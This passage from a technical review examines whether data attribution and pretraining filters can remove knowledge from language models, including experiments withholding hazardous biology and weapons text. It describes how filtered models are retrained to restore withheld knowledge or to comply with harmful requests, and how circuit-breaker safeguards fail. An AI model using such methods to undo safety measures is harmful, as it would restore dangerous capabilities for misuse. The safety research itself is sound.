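An influence score estimates the effect of removing one document while keeping all the others. When many documents support a fact, removing one changes little because the model can still learn the fact from the rest, but removing all of them can have a large effect.

The line fitted earlier to the BLOOM results shows how large the discrepancy can be. By that line, going from 10,000 documents to 9,999 lowers accuracy by about 0.0004 points. Multiplying this by the 9,990 documents that a 99.9 percent filter would catch gives a predicted loss of 4.3 points, but the line shows a loss of 30 points when all of them are removed. The estimate is correct for removing one document, but the total is too small by a factor of seven because each removal makes the remaining documents more important.

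Adding up effects can also overstate the loss. If a model needs both the sentence about the pyramid and the one about Giza to answer the question, removing either one makes it fail. The sum of the two effects is then twice the effect of removing both.

Yu and colleagues found that two attribution methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, missed a larger share of the documents supporting a fact when more documents stated it. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on invented facts (for example, that a made-up function always returns the same value) and varied the number, N, of differently worded documents that stated each fact. They measured recall as the share of those N documents that a method ranked in its top N. As N rose from 1 to 50, recall fell from 0.88 to 0.07 for TRAK and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC. Keyword search did well throughout because the invented names were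 distinctive.

According to the researchers, recall is low because the few words that state the fact carry most of the useful signal, and averaging over the whole document dilutes it. The log-odds loss makes those words stand out. Switching to it, with no other change, raised the average recall of the plain gradient product from 0.07 to 0.99 on the made-up functions, but only from 0.04 to 0.22 on a harder task with invented sorting rules.

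Another reason to expect low scores for well-supported facts is that a model that has read 50 statements of a fact predicts it confidently, so the factor (1 − p) is close to zero for all 50 documents. A score near zero correctly estimates the effect of removing any one of them, but it is a poor guide to which documents to remove together. Yu and colleagues dropped the factor, departing from the formula for single removals, which may be why their version chose better groups.

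An older result from *TRAK* fits this explanation. *TRAK* tested how well summed scores predicted the outputs of image classifiers retrained on random subsets of the data. Leaving out its version of the same factor lowered the correlation between the summed scores and the outputs from 0.499 to 0.391. Different scores therefore seem to work best for random subsets and for targeted deletion, but this evidence is at most suggestive because one comparison used images and the other used facts.

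#### Random subsets rarely remove a whole fact

Some methods estimate documents' effects by retraining models instead of using gradients. The best known are datamodels, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, then fit a linear regression that predicts a model's output from the documents in its training subset. Each document's coefficient is its estimated influence on that output.

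This accounts for chance and averages each coefficient over many versions of the rest of the corpus, but it still misses redundancy. If each subset is a random half of the corpus, a typical run will keep about 25 of the 50 documents that support a fact, which may be enough for the model to learn it. The chance that a run loses all 50 is less than one in a quadrillion. The regression will give each document a coefficient near zero, and because it is linear, it will predict that removing all 50 does almost nothing.

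The common test of attribution scores has the same limitation, because a method could do well on it without helping to predict the effect of deleting every document that supports a fact. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026), for instance, compares summed scores with the results of 100 retraining runs that each keep half the training text.

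### Counterfactual memorization

Zhang and colleagues put this blind spot to use. They wanted to tell apart text that a model has memorised from one particular document and text that it could predict anyway. Their measure, counterfactual memorization, is a difference between two averages, as *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) sets out:

*mem(x) = average of M(model, x) over models trained with x − average of M(model, x) over models trained without x*

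Here x is the text and M is a model's accuracy in predicting the words of x. Zhang and colleagues estimated it with the 400 models described at the start, each trained on a random quarter of the documents.

A phrase that appears in many documents gets a low value, because models that never saw x learned it from the others. Zhang and colleagues intended this, to leave out common knowledge. According to *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), the texts with high values were mostly unconventional, such as text in capitals, tables, bullet lists and passages in several languages.

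A model may therefore have learned what a document contains even if the document's value is low. Suppose 50 documents state the same fact in nearly the same words. A model trained without one of them has still been trained on about 12 of the other 49, and fewer than one in a million such models will have been trained on none. All 50 documents could have values near zero even though the model has learned the fact perfectly.

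The design could measure knowledge of facts if researchers kept or dropped all of a fact's supporting documents together. Each model would then be trained without any supporting documents for some facts, and researchers could still use one collection of models to test every fact. They would need a way to find the supporting documents, which would have the same matching problems as name-based filters.

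### One training step in place of retraining

Even one retraining run at the scale of C4 was too expensive for Chang and colleagues, so they used the one-step test described earlier, which adds text instead of removing it. For each of 5,415 facts, they ran the test on their 8-billion-parameter model separately with each of the ten highest-ranked passages, and they averaged the changes in the probability of the correct answer.

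In a search of all of C4, a training step on a passage found by TrackStar raised the probability of the correct answer by 2.11 percentage points on average, compared with 0.83 points for a passage found by keyword search. In a smaller search limited to 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, the gains were 0.90 points for TrackStar, 0.41 for keyword search and 0.52 for sentences labelled as stating the fact. As in the retraining checks, the labelled sentences had less effect than those found by attribution.

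The Wikipedia search also included older methods. One was equivalent to the method of *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024), which had previously searched only a small part of a corpus. It gained 0.85 points, close to TrackStar. TRAK reproduced its published ranking score of about 0.4 when Chang and colleagues gave it 300 wrong candidates per fact, as earlier tests had. When it had all 19.6 million sentences to choose from, the score fell to 0.001 and the average gain was slightly negative. Good results on a small set of candidates are therefore weak evidence that a method can search a pretraining corpus.

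The one-step test intervenes on a large model and takes little enough compute to repeat for thousands of facts. It can show that a passage pushes the finished model towards an answer, and it can be used to compare search methods on the same model. It does not show whether the model would know less if it had been trained without the passage.

The model had already been trained on C4 twice, so a passage that taught it a fact early on may have no further effect because the model already gives the correct answer a high probability. Chang and colleagues suggest that a similar effect explains why the highest-ranked passages for the most common facts state the fact less often than those for moderately common facts.

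The test also measures each passage separately, so it can't detect redundancy. Ten passages that each raise the probability by 2 points might together raise it by much less than 20, and removing all ten might have no effect if the corpus contains a thousand more like them.

It also measures the effect immediately, before any forgetting. In the experiments with invented passages described earlier, much of the gain from reading a passage faded as training continued. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) reports a similar result for single examples. It pretrains pairs of models that are identical in every weight up to step 199 and whose training then differs in one row of one batch. The effect of the changed row has decayed by the end of the run, so its measured size depends heavily on when it is measured.

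Finally, the test favours gradient methods by design. For a small step of plain gradient descent, the change in the loss is:

*change in loss on q after a step on d ≈ −(step size) × ∇L(q)ᵀ × ∇L(d)*

This is the influence score without the curvature correction. The match isn't exact because the optimiser Chang and colleagues used rescales its steps, and a plain gradient product did poorly in their C4 search, with a gain of 0.04 points. Still, a method that selects passages by comparing gradients has an advantage over keyword search on a test that takes a gradient step. Retraining gives no such advantage, so the results of Yu and colleagues are better evidence that influential text and supporting text differ, even though their model was 27 times smaller.

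### Retraining from scratch

The checks on facts all began with a pretrained model, but *TRAK* includes one test with models trained from scratch to match images with captions. Deleting the 400 highest-ranked examples for an image, less than 0.5 percent of the training set, lowered the similarity between the model's representations of the image and its caption by 0.36, averaged over ten runs, compared with 0.11 for deleting the 400 most similar examples.

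For language models, the closest experiment is by Dai and colleagues, on grammar. They trained five models of about 67 million parameters from scratch on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. They tested each model on 15 grammatical phenomena by checking whether it gave a correct sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical incorrect one. For each phenomenon, they used EK-FAC to rank the training sentences, skipped those that showed the construction directly, and deleted the 60,000 highest-ranked of the rest, about 2.5 percent of the corpus. Then they retrained with the same starting parameters and data order.

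Deleting the sentences chosen for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on it more than deleting 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency did. This happened for all 15 phenomena in all five models, and the extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The damage was mostly limited to the targeted phenomenon, where accuracy fell by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 on the others.

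Some of the largest drops are hard to interpret as lost knowledge because the original models had barely learned the constructions being tested. On one kind of question formation, those models were right 31 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. But the results were consistent across phenomena and starting points, which makes this the most convincing evidence that influence scores can find text that matters in pretraining, even when that text contains no direct example of what the test measures.

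It isn't clear how far the result carries over to facts. Millions of sentences with related structures can support a rule of grammar, while a person's birthplace has far fewer sources. Sindlinger and colleagues tested both kinds of knowledge. They removed sentences using name matching and grammatical filters, retrained, and then checked whether influence scores would have ranked the removed sentences highly. The scores did worse on facts. For one grammatical phenomenon, up to 86 percent of the ten highest-ranked sentences were of the removed kind, compared with at most 35 percent for facts with one corpus and 26 percent with Wikipedia.

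No known published run has pretrained a large language model from scratch without documents found by attribution. Chang and colleagues had the rankings to attempt one. Deleting the ten highest-ranked passages for each of their 5,415 facts would remove at most 54,150 passages, or 0.015 percent of C4, and one retrained model would be enough to test all the facts together. But ten passages are far too few for common facts, because by the BLOOM line, losing 10 documents out of 10,000 lowers accuracy by only about 0.004 points.

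For each common fact, a useful experiment would have to delete the thousands of passages ranked highest by the attribution method, as many as there are documents that state the fact. It would also need comparison models, one trained without the same amount of text found by keyword search and one without the same amount chosen at random. With an 8-billion-parameter model, that means at least three new pretraining runs in addition to the baseline.

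## Retraining without hazardous biology text

Researchers have tested topic filters, unlike attribution methods, by pretraining large language models from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues withheld text on hazardous biology from a series of 6.9-billion-parameter models. Researchers at Anthropic withheld text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both groups were mainly interested in safety. Once a developer releases a model's parameters, anyone can train away its refusals, so a model that never learned the hazardous material would be safer than one that declines to discuss it.

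### Choosing the documents

O'Brien and colleagues started with 24,453 scientific papers on hazardous topics, collected by the makers of the WMDP-Bio test. They had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, extract technical terms from 15,231 of these papers and then check that each term was relevant. They compared how often each term occurred in the hazardous-topic papers and in papers on general biology, and dropped any term with less than 40 percent of its occurrences in the hazardous-topic papers. The first stage of the filter flags every document that contains at least two of the remaining 6,178 terms.

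A published sample of the list includes terms common in ordinary biology, such as "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells", so a document with two matches may contain nothing hazardous.

The second stage is a classifier that gives each flagged document a score between 0 and 1. The researchers trained it on 198,184 documents, including papers on hazardous topics, papers on general biology, versions of both rewritten as lectures, articles or exams, and web pages that Llama had labelled. They removed any document that scored above 0.0105, so a flagged document stayed only if the classifier rated it almost certainly harmless. Building and running both stages took less than 1 percent of the computation needed to train one model.

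Llama labelled 8,538 of about 75,000 web documents flagged by the term list, or 11 percent, as hazardous. If these documents were typical, the list removed roughly eight harmless documents for every hazardous one. Even with the classifier, the filter removed a news report on oil prices that mentioned a new variant of COVID-19. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their filters probably have many false positives and say they preferred removing too much to missing hazardous text.

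Recall is harder to judge. The term list caught 98 percent of the hazardous documents in a labelled set, but the only web documents in that set were ones the list had already flagged, so the test couldn't show which hazardous web documents it had missed. The figure therefore measures how well the list recognises scientific papers and rewritten versions of them.

### The training runs

Every model first trained on 500 billion tokens from DCLM, an English web corpus of about 410 million documents. It then trained on a final 50 billion tokens, half from new web text and the rest mainly from scientific papers, Wikipedia articles and examples of instructions with answers. O'Brien and colleagues included more science than usual in this final phase to raise the baseline model's score on hazardous biology, which gave the filters more knowledge to remove. One run took about five days on 128 high-end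 graphics processors.

They reported two main filtered models:

| Filter | First 500 billion tokens | Final 50 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Term list only, 8.42% of documents removed | Term list only, 9.36% removed |
| Weak | Term list only, 8.42% removed | Term list and classifier, 4.96% removed |

The two filters differ less than their names suggest, because they are identical for the first ten elevenths of training. Each removed about 35 million documents in that phase alone.

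### What the filtered models scored

The hazardous biology scores below come from the two WMDP-Bio subsets described earlier. The first contains multiple-choice questions that are hard to guess from the options, and the second is used for cloze scoring. The remaining tests measure general ability. MMLU consists of exam questions in 57 subjects, PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning, LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag tests whether it can pick the most plausible continuation of a text.

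| Test | Baseline | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazardous biology, cloze | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| PIQA | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| LAMBADA | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |
| Average of the four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Both filters clearly lowered scores on hazardous biology, while general scores barely changed. The weak filter's higher general average comes almost entirely from LAMBADA, and that gain is doubtful because the baseline model's LAMBADA score is 51.9 percent elsewhere in the paper instead of 47.1. Using the higher baseline score would shrink the gain from 7 points to about 2.

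O'Brien and colleagues didn't train a control model with randomly chosen documents removed. The general tests partly make up for this, because a model that had trained badly would have done worse on those too. They also plotted results for school and college biology, and described the effects on all the general tests as minor. This makes it unlikely that the filtered models failed the hazardous questions just because they knew less biology in general. But these biology tests are much easier than WMDP-Bio, so they can't rule out a loss of advanced but harmless biology knowledge.

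The researchers also trained two models using the classifier to filter the first 500 billion tokens, so flagged documents that it cleared stayed in the training data. The model whose final-phase data was also filtered with the classifier scored 35.3 percent on multiple choice and 25.7 percent on cloze. The model whose final-phase data was filtered with only the term list scored 36.8 and 25.2 percent. Keeping the cleared documents made little difference to the hazardous biology scores, which suggests that the models learned little from those documents that would help on the test.

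The results aren't precise enough to rank the four filters. The strong-filter model got about 12 more of the 868 multiple-choice questions right than the weak-filter model, but about 25 fewer of the 1,076 cloze questions. With one model per filter, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

### Why multiple choice stayed above chance

Estimates of how much knowledge survived differ greatly between the two tests. If a score of 25 percent, the level of random chance, counts as no knowledge, the surviving share on multiple choice is 58 percent with the strong filter and 50 percent with the weak one. On cloze, it is about zero with the strong filter and 16 percent with the weak one.

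#### Guessing from the options

The filtered models may have scored above 25 percent on multiple choice by ruling out unlikely options. As calculated earlier, three other language models scored between 26.8 and 33.5 percent on this subset without seeing the questions. The surviving share depends heavily on which floor is right:

| Assumed floor | Surviving share, strong filter | Surviving share, weak filter |
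|---|---|---|
| 25% (random chance) | 58% | 50% |
| 28.7% (middle of the three models) | 47% | 37% |
| 33.5% (best of the three models) | 20% | 5% |

The highest floor is probably too high for the filtered models, because the model that set it was much larger and knew more biology. The filters also seem to have weakened the models' ability to guess. On the 405 questions that all three models could answer from the options alone, the baseline scored 73.3 percent, the strong-filter model 49.1 and the weak-filter model 56.8. The filtered models still scored well above chance, so they could use some of the clues in the options.

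Another test supports the guessing explanation. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 new multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers on hazardous topics, and told it to avoid making the correct answer the longest. They report that the filtered model scored close to chance on these questions, even though the format was still multiple choice. However, the new questions may also be harder, and the paper shows the scores only in a bar chart.

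O'Brien and colleagues also searched for changes to the models' internal activations that produced correct answers to 32 practice questions. These changes raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores on other questions but not their cloze scores. The researchers suspect that the changes taught the models general tricks for multiple choice. If they had revealed hidden knowledge, the cloze scores should probably have risen too.

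#### Partial knowledge

The models may also have kept enough real knowledge to recognise an answer but not enough to make it the most probable text. This knowledge could come from general biology that the filter left in the corpus, or from hazardous documents it missed.

The cloze test's lower sensitivity to such knowledge doesn't by itself explain the results. If half of the baseline's advantage on cloze had survived, the filtered models would have scored about 30.7 percent. The weak-filter model fell short of this by about 42 questions and the strong-filter model by about 67, which is more than chance in answering individual questions would usually produce. The results from the two formats are consistent only if the surviving knowledge is too weak to show up on cloze at all.

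#### Different questions and unfamiliar words

The gap between the formats is also hard to interpret because the two subsets contain different questions. The cloze set still includes many of the questions that are easy to guess from the options, while the multiple-choice subset includes questions that don't work in cloze form. At least 671 questions are in both subsets, and scoring the models on only those would show how much of the gap is due to the format.

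Unfamiliar vocabulary could lower the cloze scores too. The filter removed documents because they contained technical terms, and many of the answers consist of such terms. A model that has rarely seen a word may give it an unreliable probability even if it has some idea of the answer. In the Persian experiment, replacing text about a subject with neutral sentences lowered scores on statements much more than scores on questions, so the measured effect of changing the corpus can depend on the form of the test.

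Much of the multiple-choice score above 25 percent probably comes from guessing, and the rest from a little partial knowledge. The cloze results show that the filtered models rarely rank the correct answer highest when each answer is scored separately, but they don't rule out some knowledge of the subject. Measuring how well a model scores without that knowledge would help settle the question, for example by testing a model of the same size trained with all advanced biology removed.

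### Relearning the withheld subject

The developer of an open model also needs to know how easily someone could restore the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues measured this by training their finished models on the collection of hazardous-topic papers. Each run covered the collection twice, totaling 305 million tokens and up to 10,000 training steps. They did four runs per model, two adjusting all its parameters and two adjusting only a small set of added parameters, and averaged the results.

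This was a demanding test because the models trained on a collection that includes papers the makers of WMDP-Bio had used to write the questions, so the text contained some of the answers. The test was also much longer than earlier ones of this kind, the longest of which had run for 3,000 steps.

O'Brien and colleagues, who plot accuracy against training steps, write that all the models improved but the filtered ones were still noticeably below the baseline at the end. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its own activations when a hazardous topic comes up. The circuit-broken model returned to the baseline's level after only a little training.

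Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, describe the same result differently, writing that recovering the lost performance takes up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, and costs less than 100 dollars in computing power. In their own experiments on protein sequence models, further training did restore the lost performance, and they count a model as recovered once it matches the unfiltered model of the same size. The language models hadn't recovered by that definition. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training at 10,000 steps, so full recovery would take more than that.

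The practical disagreement is smaller than the wording suggests. O'Brien and colleagues claim only "resistance", and say they don't expect filtering to withstand training on unlimited amounts of good text. They point out that a few thousand more steps would cost an attacker very little. The 305 million tokens are only about 0.06 percent of each model's pretraining tokens.

They think the difficulty of finding suitable text might stop an attacker. They note that WMDP's makers spent over 200,000 dollars on its datasets and tests. That figure includes writing the tests and covers subjects other than biology, so collecting a similar set of papers would cost less. Dangerous material might be harder to find than these papers, which the makers chose as a relatively harmless substitute. Nobody has measured how the quality of the text affects the speed of relearning.

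Even a model with no prior knowledge would improve if trained on such text, so the result is better evidence of how hard the knowledge is to restore than of whether any had survived.

### Information in the prompt

A filtered model can still use hazardous information given in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with the 1,000 questions that Claude had written. The filtered models scored close to chance on the questions alone, but they did almost as well as the baseline on an "open-book" version, in which the prompt included the abstract that contained the answer.

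This also helps explain their low scores on the other tests. The filtered models understood the questions well enough to find the answer in a passage and could handle the multiple-choice format, so without the passage they mainly lacked the facts. The evidence would be weaker if the models could answer many of the questions by matching words in the abstract to words in the options, which takes little understanding of biology.

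The result matters for models that can search the web, since a search might return the documents that the filter removed. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it worse at using the abstracts. But when the researchers first trained the models on the hazardous-topic papers and then supplied the abstracts, every combination of safeguards failed. O'Brien and colleagues see a possible advantage for models that run only on a developer's own computers, because the developer could give only trusted users access to a database of the withheld material.

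### Adding false documents

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to make the filter more effective by teaching the models false information about the subject. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rewrite the hazardous-topic papers in two ways. One version changed names, numbers and technical terms in ways meant to seem plausible to a non-expert. The other replaced most of the content with garbled school-level cell biology. The researchers added one version or the other to the final phase of training for models whose data had been screened with the strong filter.

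The false documents slightly slowed relearning, as measured by multiple-choice questions. On the other tests they had no benefit and often raised the models' scores. The higher scores are surprising, since false statements shouldn't teach a model the right answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the documents made the models more familiar with biological language, which helped them exploit clues in the questions. They also suspect that rewriting each paper separately produced contradictory claims instead of a consistent set of false beliefs.

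Some true information may also have survived the rewriting. Claude's instructions for the plausible version were to leave common biological knowledge unchanged, and it may have failed to change some advanced facts. Either way, text about a subject can raise a model's score without stating the facts in the test, so a small rise on WMDP-Bio isn't good evidence of hazardous knowledge.

#### Knowledge and behaviour

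Filtering may be less effective against unwanted behaviour than against unwanted knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another group, one trained without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to retrain into complying with harmful requests, and it complied more often when the prompt contained examples of compliance. They propose that precise facts come from a small share of documents, which a filter can remove, while a model can learn a style such as rudeness from almost any text. Two small models are weak evidence for such a general claim, but the claim fits the attribution experiments' results for facts and grammar.

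### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic's researchers found a smaller effect with a different filter. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared several ways of scoring documents for harmful content about weapons:

- a small language model trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text
- the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with written rules about what counts as harmful (they tried two sets of rules)
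- a comparison between an ordinary model and one specialised in harmful text, which flags documents that the specialised model finds much easier to predict
- a simple classifier based on words and pairs of words
- a search for names on a list of hazardous items

The researchers had no labelled documents to test these methods on, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. Its answers to ordinary science questions served as the harmless documents, and answers to WMDP questions from a version without safety training served as the harmful ones. The researchers rated the methods by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. One of the prompted versions of Claude scored 0.96, and the small trained model scored 0.94. They left the list of names out of this comparison because it was meant to catch only some kinds of harmful text.

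Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the whole corpus would have cost too much, so Chen and colleagues used the small model to score every document and removed those above a threshold. They checked samples of the flagged documents by hand, and the samples matched what they wanted to remove. This check supports the filter's precision, but it doesn't measure recall, the share of target documents that the filter caught.

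They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered text and one on filtered text. To give both the same number of documents, they drew the filtered corpus from a larger pool. This avoids the shorter training run that complicated Kandpal and colleagues' experiment and the repeated text in O'Brien and colleagues' filtered runs. The filtered model was trained on some documents that the other model wasn't, but these should matter little unless they cover the same subjects as the removed ones.

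#### A small drop from a low starting point

At the threshold Chen and colleagues selected, accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, each with a stated margin of ±0.4 points. They describe the result as a 33 percent reduction in performance relative to chance (25 percent), which means that 67 percent survived:

*(30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 = 67 percent*

The filtered model showed no significant drop on general exam questions, chemistry and biology questions, prose or code. Results for mathematics varied between thresholds without a clear pattern.

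The baseline model scored only 8.7 points above chance, so small errors in the scores would greatly change the surviving share. If one score were 0.4 points too high and the other 0.4 points too low, the true share could be as low as 59 percent or as high as 75 percent. The share is even more sensitive to the floor, which is the score a model could get without the knowledge by using clues in the questions. With a floor of 27 percent, the surviving share would be 57 percent, and with a floor of 29 percent it would be 38 percent. Since WMDP-Bio contains many guessable questions, a floor above 25 percent is likely.

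The choice of threshold may also make the filter look better than it is. Chen and colleagues tried several thresholds and compared them on the same tests they used to report the result. The best of several noisy results tends to be partly due to luck. Training a new pair of models with the same threshold would show whether the drop recurs.

Anthropic's result is closer to O'Brien and colleagues' when both are measured as the share of above-chance accuracy that survives filtering. On the full set of WMDP-Bio questions, including the easily guessed ones, O'Brien and colleagues' biology baseline scored 52.8 percent, the strong-filter model 39.9 and the weak-filter model 41.2. Taking 25 percent as chance, the two filtered models kept 54 and 58 percent of the baseline's above-chance accuracy, not far below Anthropic's 67 percent. The drops in points differ more (12 to 13 against 3), mainly because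 the biology baseline started much further above chance.

Chen and colleagues don't say how much text their filter removed, and they describe the model only as medium-sized. Without those details, nobody can tell whether the remaining difference comes from the filter, the model or the test questions, which in their case weren't limited to biology.

#### The filter that didn't lower the score

Chen and colleagues also trained models with two combined filters. Adding the list of hazardous names to the small classifier brought no consistent improvement, perhaps because the classifier already caught most documents that contained those names. A two-step filter that added the prompted version of Claude slightly raised the score on hazardous questions instead of lowering it, although the prompted Claude had been the best classifier in the earlier comparison.

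They suggest that the documents written by Claude were too different from real web pages to be a good test. A classifier can easily learn to recognise direct answers to exam questions and still do poorly on a long page that mentions something hazardous in passing. They also suggest that a prompt may define harm too coarsely, while a model trained on examples can learn finer distinctions.

The order of the steps may also matter. If Claude reviewed only documents that the small classifier had flagged, as the second stage does in O'Brien and colleagues' pipeline, it could only return documents to the corpus, and any mistakes would put hazardous text back. This could explain why the score didn't fall, but not why it rose. The rise may be chance, since all the scores lie within a few points of one another, or the documents that replaced the removed ones may have included some useful science.

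A filter's high score on labelled examples doesn't guarantee an effect on the trained model. The term list in the biology experiment had a precision of only 44 percent on its labelled test documents, far below what an F1 of 0.96 requires, yet it removed enough to bring cloze scores down to chance.

### Released models without a comparison run

Several developers have said that they filter harmful text from the training data of models they release. O'Brien and colleagues cite documents from Google on Gemma 3, Meta on Llama 4, Anthropic on Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and OpenAI on several systems, including its open gpt-oss models. They write that, as of August 2025, none of these documents gave precise details of what the developer removed, how it found the text, how much there was or how it judged the filter's success. They add that no developer had published a precise measure of how filtering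 changed what its model could do. Anthropic measured such an effect in an experiment, but didn't say in its write-up whether any released Claude model used the same filter.

A filtered model's test scores show what filtering achieved only when compared with those of an unfiltered version of the same model. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, for example, beat O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered baseline by 9 points on the harder multiple-choice subset. Google's filter may have removed little hazardous biology, or may have targeted other kinds of harmful text. It may also have removed a lot from a model that would otherwise have scored much higher, since Gemma 3 trained on far more text than the baseline. A low score would be just as ambiguous, because a model can do badly on hazardous questions if it is small, trained on little science, or learned to avoid the subject in later safety training.

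## What a model learns from the documents a filter misses

The number of documents a filter removes is a poor guide to what a model can still learn about the target domain. O'Brien and colleagues removed about 35 million web documents, most of them probably harmless, and nobody knows how many hazardous ones stayed in the corpus. What matters is how many are left:

*target documents left = target documents in the corpus × (1 − recall)*

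A filter can remove more documents than another and still leave more about the target domain for the model to learn from. Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 documents on that domain. One filter removes 80,000 documents, including 9,000 on the target domain, and leaves 1,000 target documents in the corpus. Another removes only 12,000 documents, including 9,900 on the target domain, and leaves 100.

Researchers rarely know what share of the target documents a real filter catches. To study the effect of missed documents, they can build a corpus in which they know every document's topic, then leave in a chosen share of the target text. These experiments vary the missed share directly, whereas the earlier estimate of what a model loses when a filter catches 90 percent of a fact's documents came from comparing different facts.

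### Spanish stories left in an English corpus

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used Spanish as the target domain because it is always clear which stories are in Spanish. They started with TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories with 466 million tokens of English, and had Claude 3 Haiku translate all of it into Spanish. The translation came to 718 million tokens because their tokenizer splits Spanish words into more pieces. They then trained 64-million-parameter models from scratch, leaving in different shares of the Spanish stories, and measured the loss on new stories in each language.

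With plain filtering, the model's loss on Spanish text fell quickly when even a small share of the Spanish stories stayed in the corpus. A filter with 99 percent recall would still leave about 7 million Spanish tokens, or many thousands of short stories. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with Korean as the target, but the filtered model was trained without any of the Korean documents, so the results cover only a perfect filter.

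A model can probably learn a language from the documents a filter misses more easily than it can learn a set of facts. It can learn the same common words and grammar from nearly any Spanish story, but it learns little about one disease from a document about another. A filter with high recall can remove every document about a rare fact and still leave many about a common one. The average loss on Spanish text can't show this difference between rare and common facts.

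Real filters also don't miss documents at random. A list of technical terms tends to miss documents that discuss the subject in everyday words. A filter with high overall recall might therefore remove every document about one fact and none about another.

### Confining the target domain to parameters that can be deleted

Shilov and colleagues compared plain filtering with Selective Gradient Masking, a method designed to tolerate missed documents. The method keeps the target text in training but confines what the model learns from that text to a reserved set of parameters. In each layer, the researchers reserved 1 of 32 attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and 64 of 2,048 units in the part that processes each token separately. When the model trains on a story labelled as Spanish, the method sets the gradients of all other parameters in the layers to zero, so only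 the reserved ones change. For a quarter of the English stories, it switches the reserved parameters off, which teaches the rest of the model to work without them. The remaining English stories and the missed Spanish ones train the whole model as usual. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero, which deletes what they had learned.

Missed stories should do less harm under this method because the reserved parameters soon predict Spanish well. When the model then trains on an unlabelled Spanish story, it has little error left to correct, and much of the correction goes to parameters that already respond to Spanish. Shilov and colleagues found some evidence of this. Even without masking, Spanish stories produced much larger gradients in the reserved parameters than English stories did.

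The other parameters received changes of similar size from both languages, so gradient size doesn't fully explain why they learned so little Spanish. The researchers suggest that the direction of the changes also matters. They took these measurements on a model trained with every Spanish story labelled, so the measurements don't show how well the separation forms when many labels are missing.

#### Measuring leakage

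To measure how much Spanish got into the rest of the model, Shilov and colleagues first trained ordinary models on all the English text plus increasing amounts of Spanish. This gave them a curve that converts a Spanish loss into a number of Spanish tokens. They defined leakage as a ratio:

*leakage = Spanish tokens that give an ordinary model the same loss ÷ Spanish tokens missed*

Plain filtering has a leakage of 100 percent by definition, since the model trains normally on every missed token. When a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was unlabelled, the model trained with gradient masking had the same Spanish loss as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of 0.7 percent. A plain filter would need a recall of 99.9 percent instead of 80 percent to miss only 965,000 tokens. In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.5 and 2 percent when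 up to 40 percent of the Spanish text was unlabelled. Leakage was higher in smaller models.

These leakage figures may be too low. Deleting parameters can leave some words with extremely low probabilities, which raises the loss without removing much knowledge. The researchers corrected for this in their other comparisons by training one adjustment per vocabulary token on text in both languages. They left this correction out of the leakage measurements to simplify comparisons between model sizes.

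With 1 percent of the Spanish text missed and the correction included, gradient masking still produced a model whose final Spanish loss was close to that of a model trained with a perfect filter and higher than that of one trained with a 99 percent filter. It also made the model worse at English, with a final loss about equal to what the model trained with the 99 percent filter had reached after 80 percent of training.

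The researchers then varied both the classifier's recall and the share of English stories it wrongly flagged as Spanish. When recall was imperfect, gradient masking removed more Spanish than filtering at most settings, and its advantage was clearest when recall was between 40 and 80 percent. Filtering gave a lower English loss at most settings. With perfect recall, filtering removed the Spanish just as well and did less damage to the English.

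### Where the method came from

Selective Gradient Masking is a variant of gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues tested on a similar problem in *Gradient Routing* (2024). They trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and treated every story containing a word such as "tree" or "forest" as target text, which made up 20 percent of the data. The researchers labelled different shares of the target stories. They added units to the model, steered learning from the labelled stories towards those units, and deleted the units after training. Brief further training on ordinary stories repaired some of the damage.

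Whenever some target stories were unlabelled, gradient routing raised the loss on target stories more than plain filtering did. This was still true after the researchers trained the models on 64 target stories to see how easily the ability returned. When every target story was labelled, filtering held up better against this further training.

Part of gradient routing's advantage came from general damage to the model. The model's loss on ordinary stories also rose, and rose more when the researchers labelled more of the target stories. Cloud and colleagues found that when all the target stories were labelled, correcting for this damage reduced gradient routing's result to about the level of RMU, the unlearning method that disrupts a model's activations.

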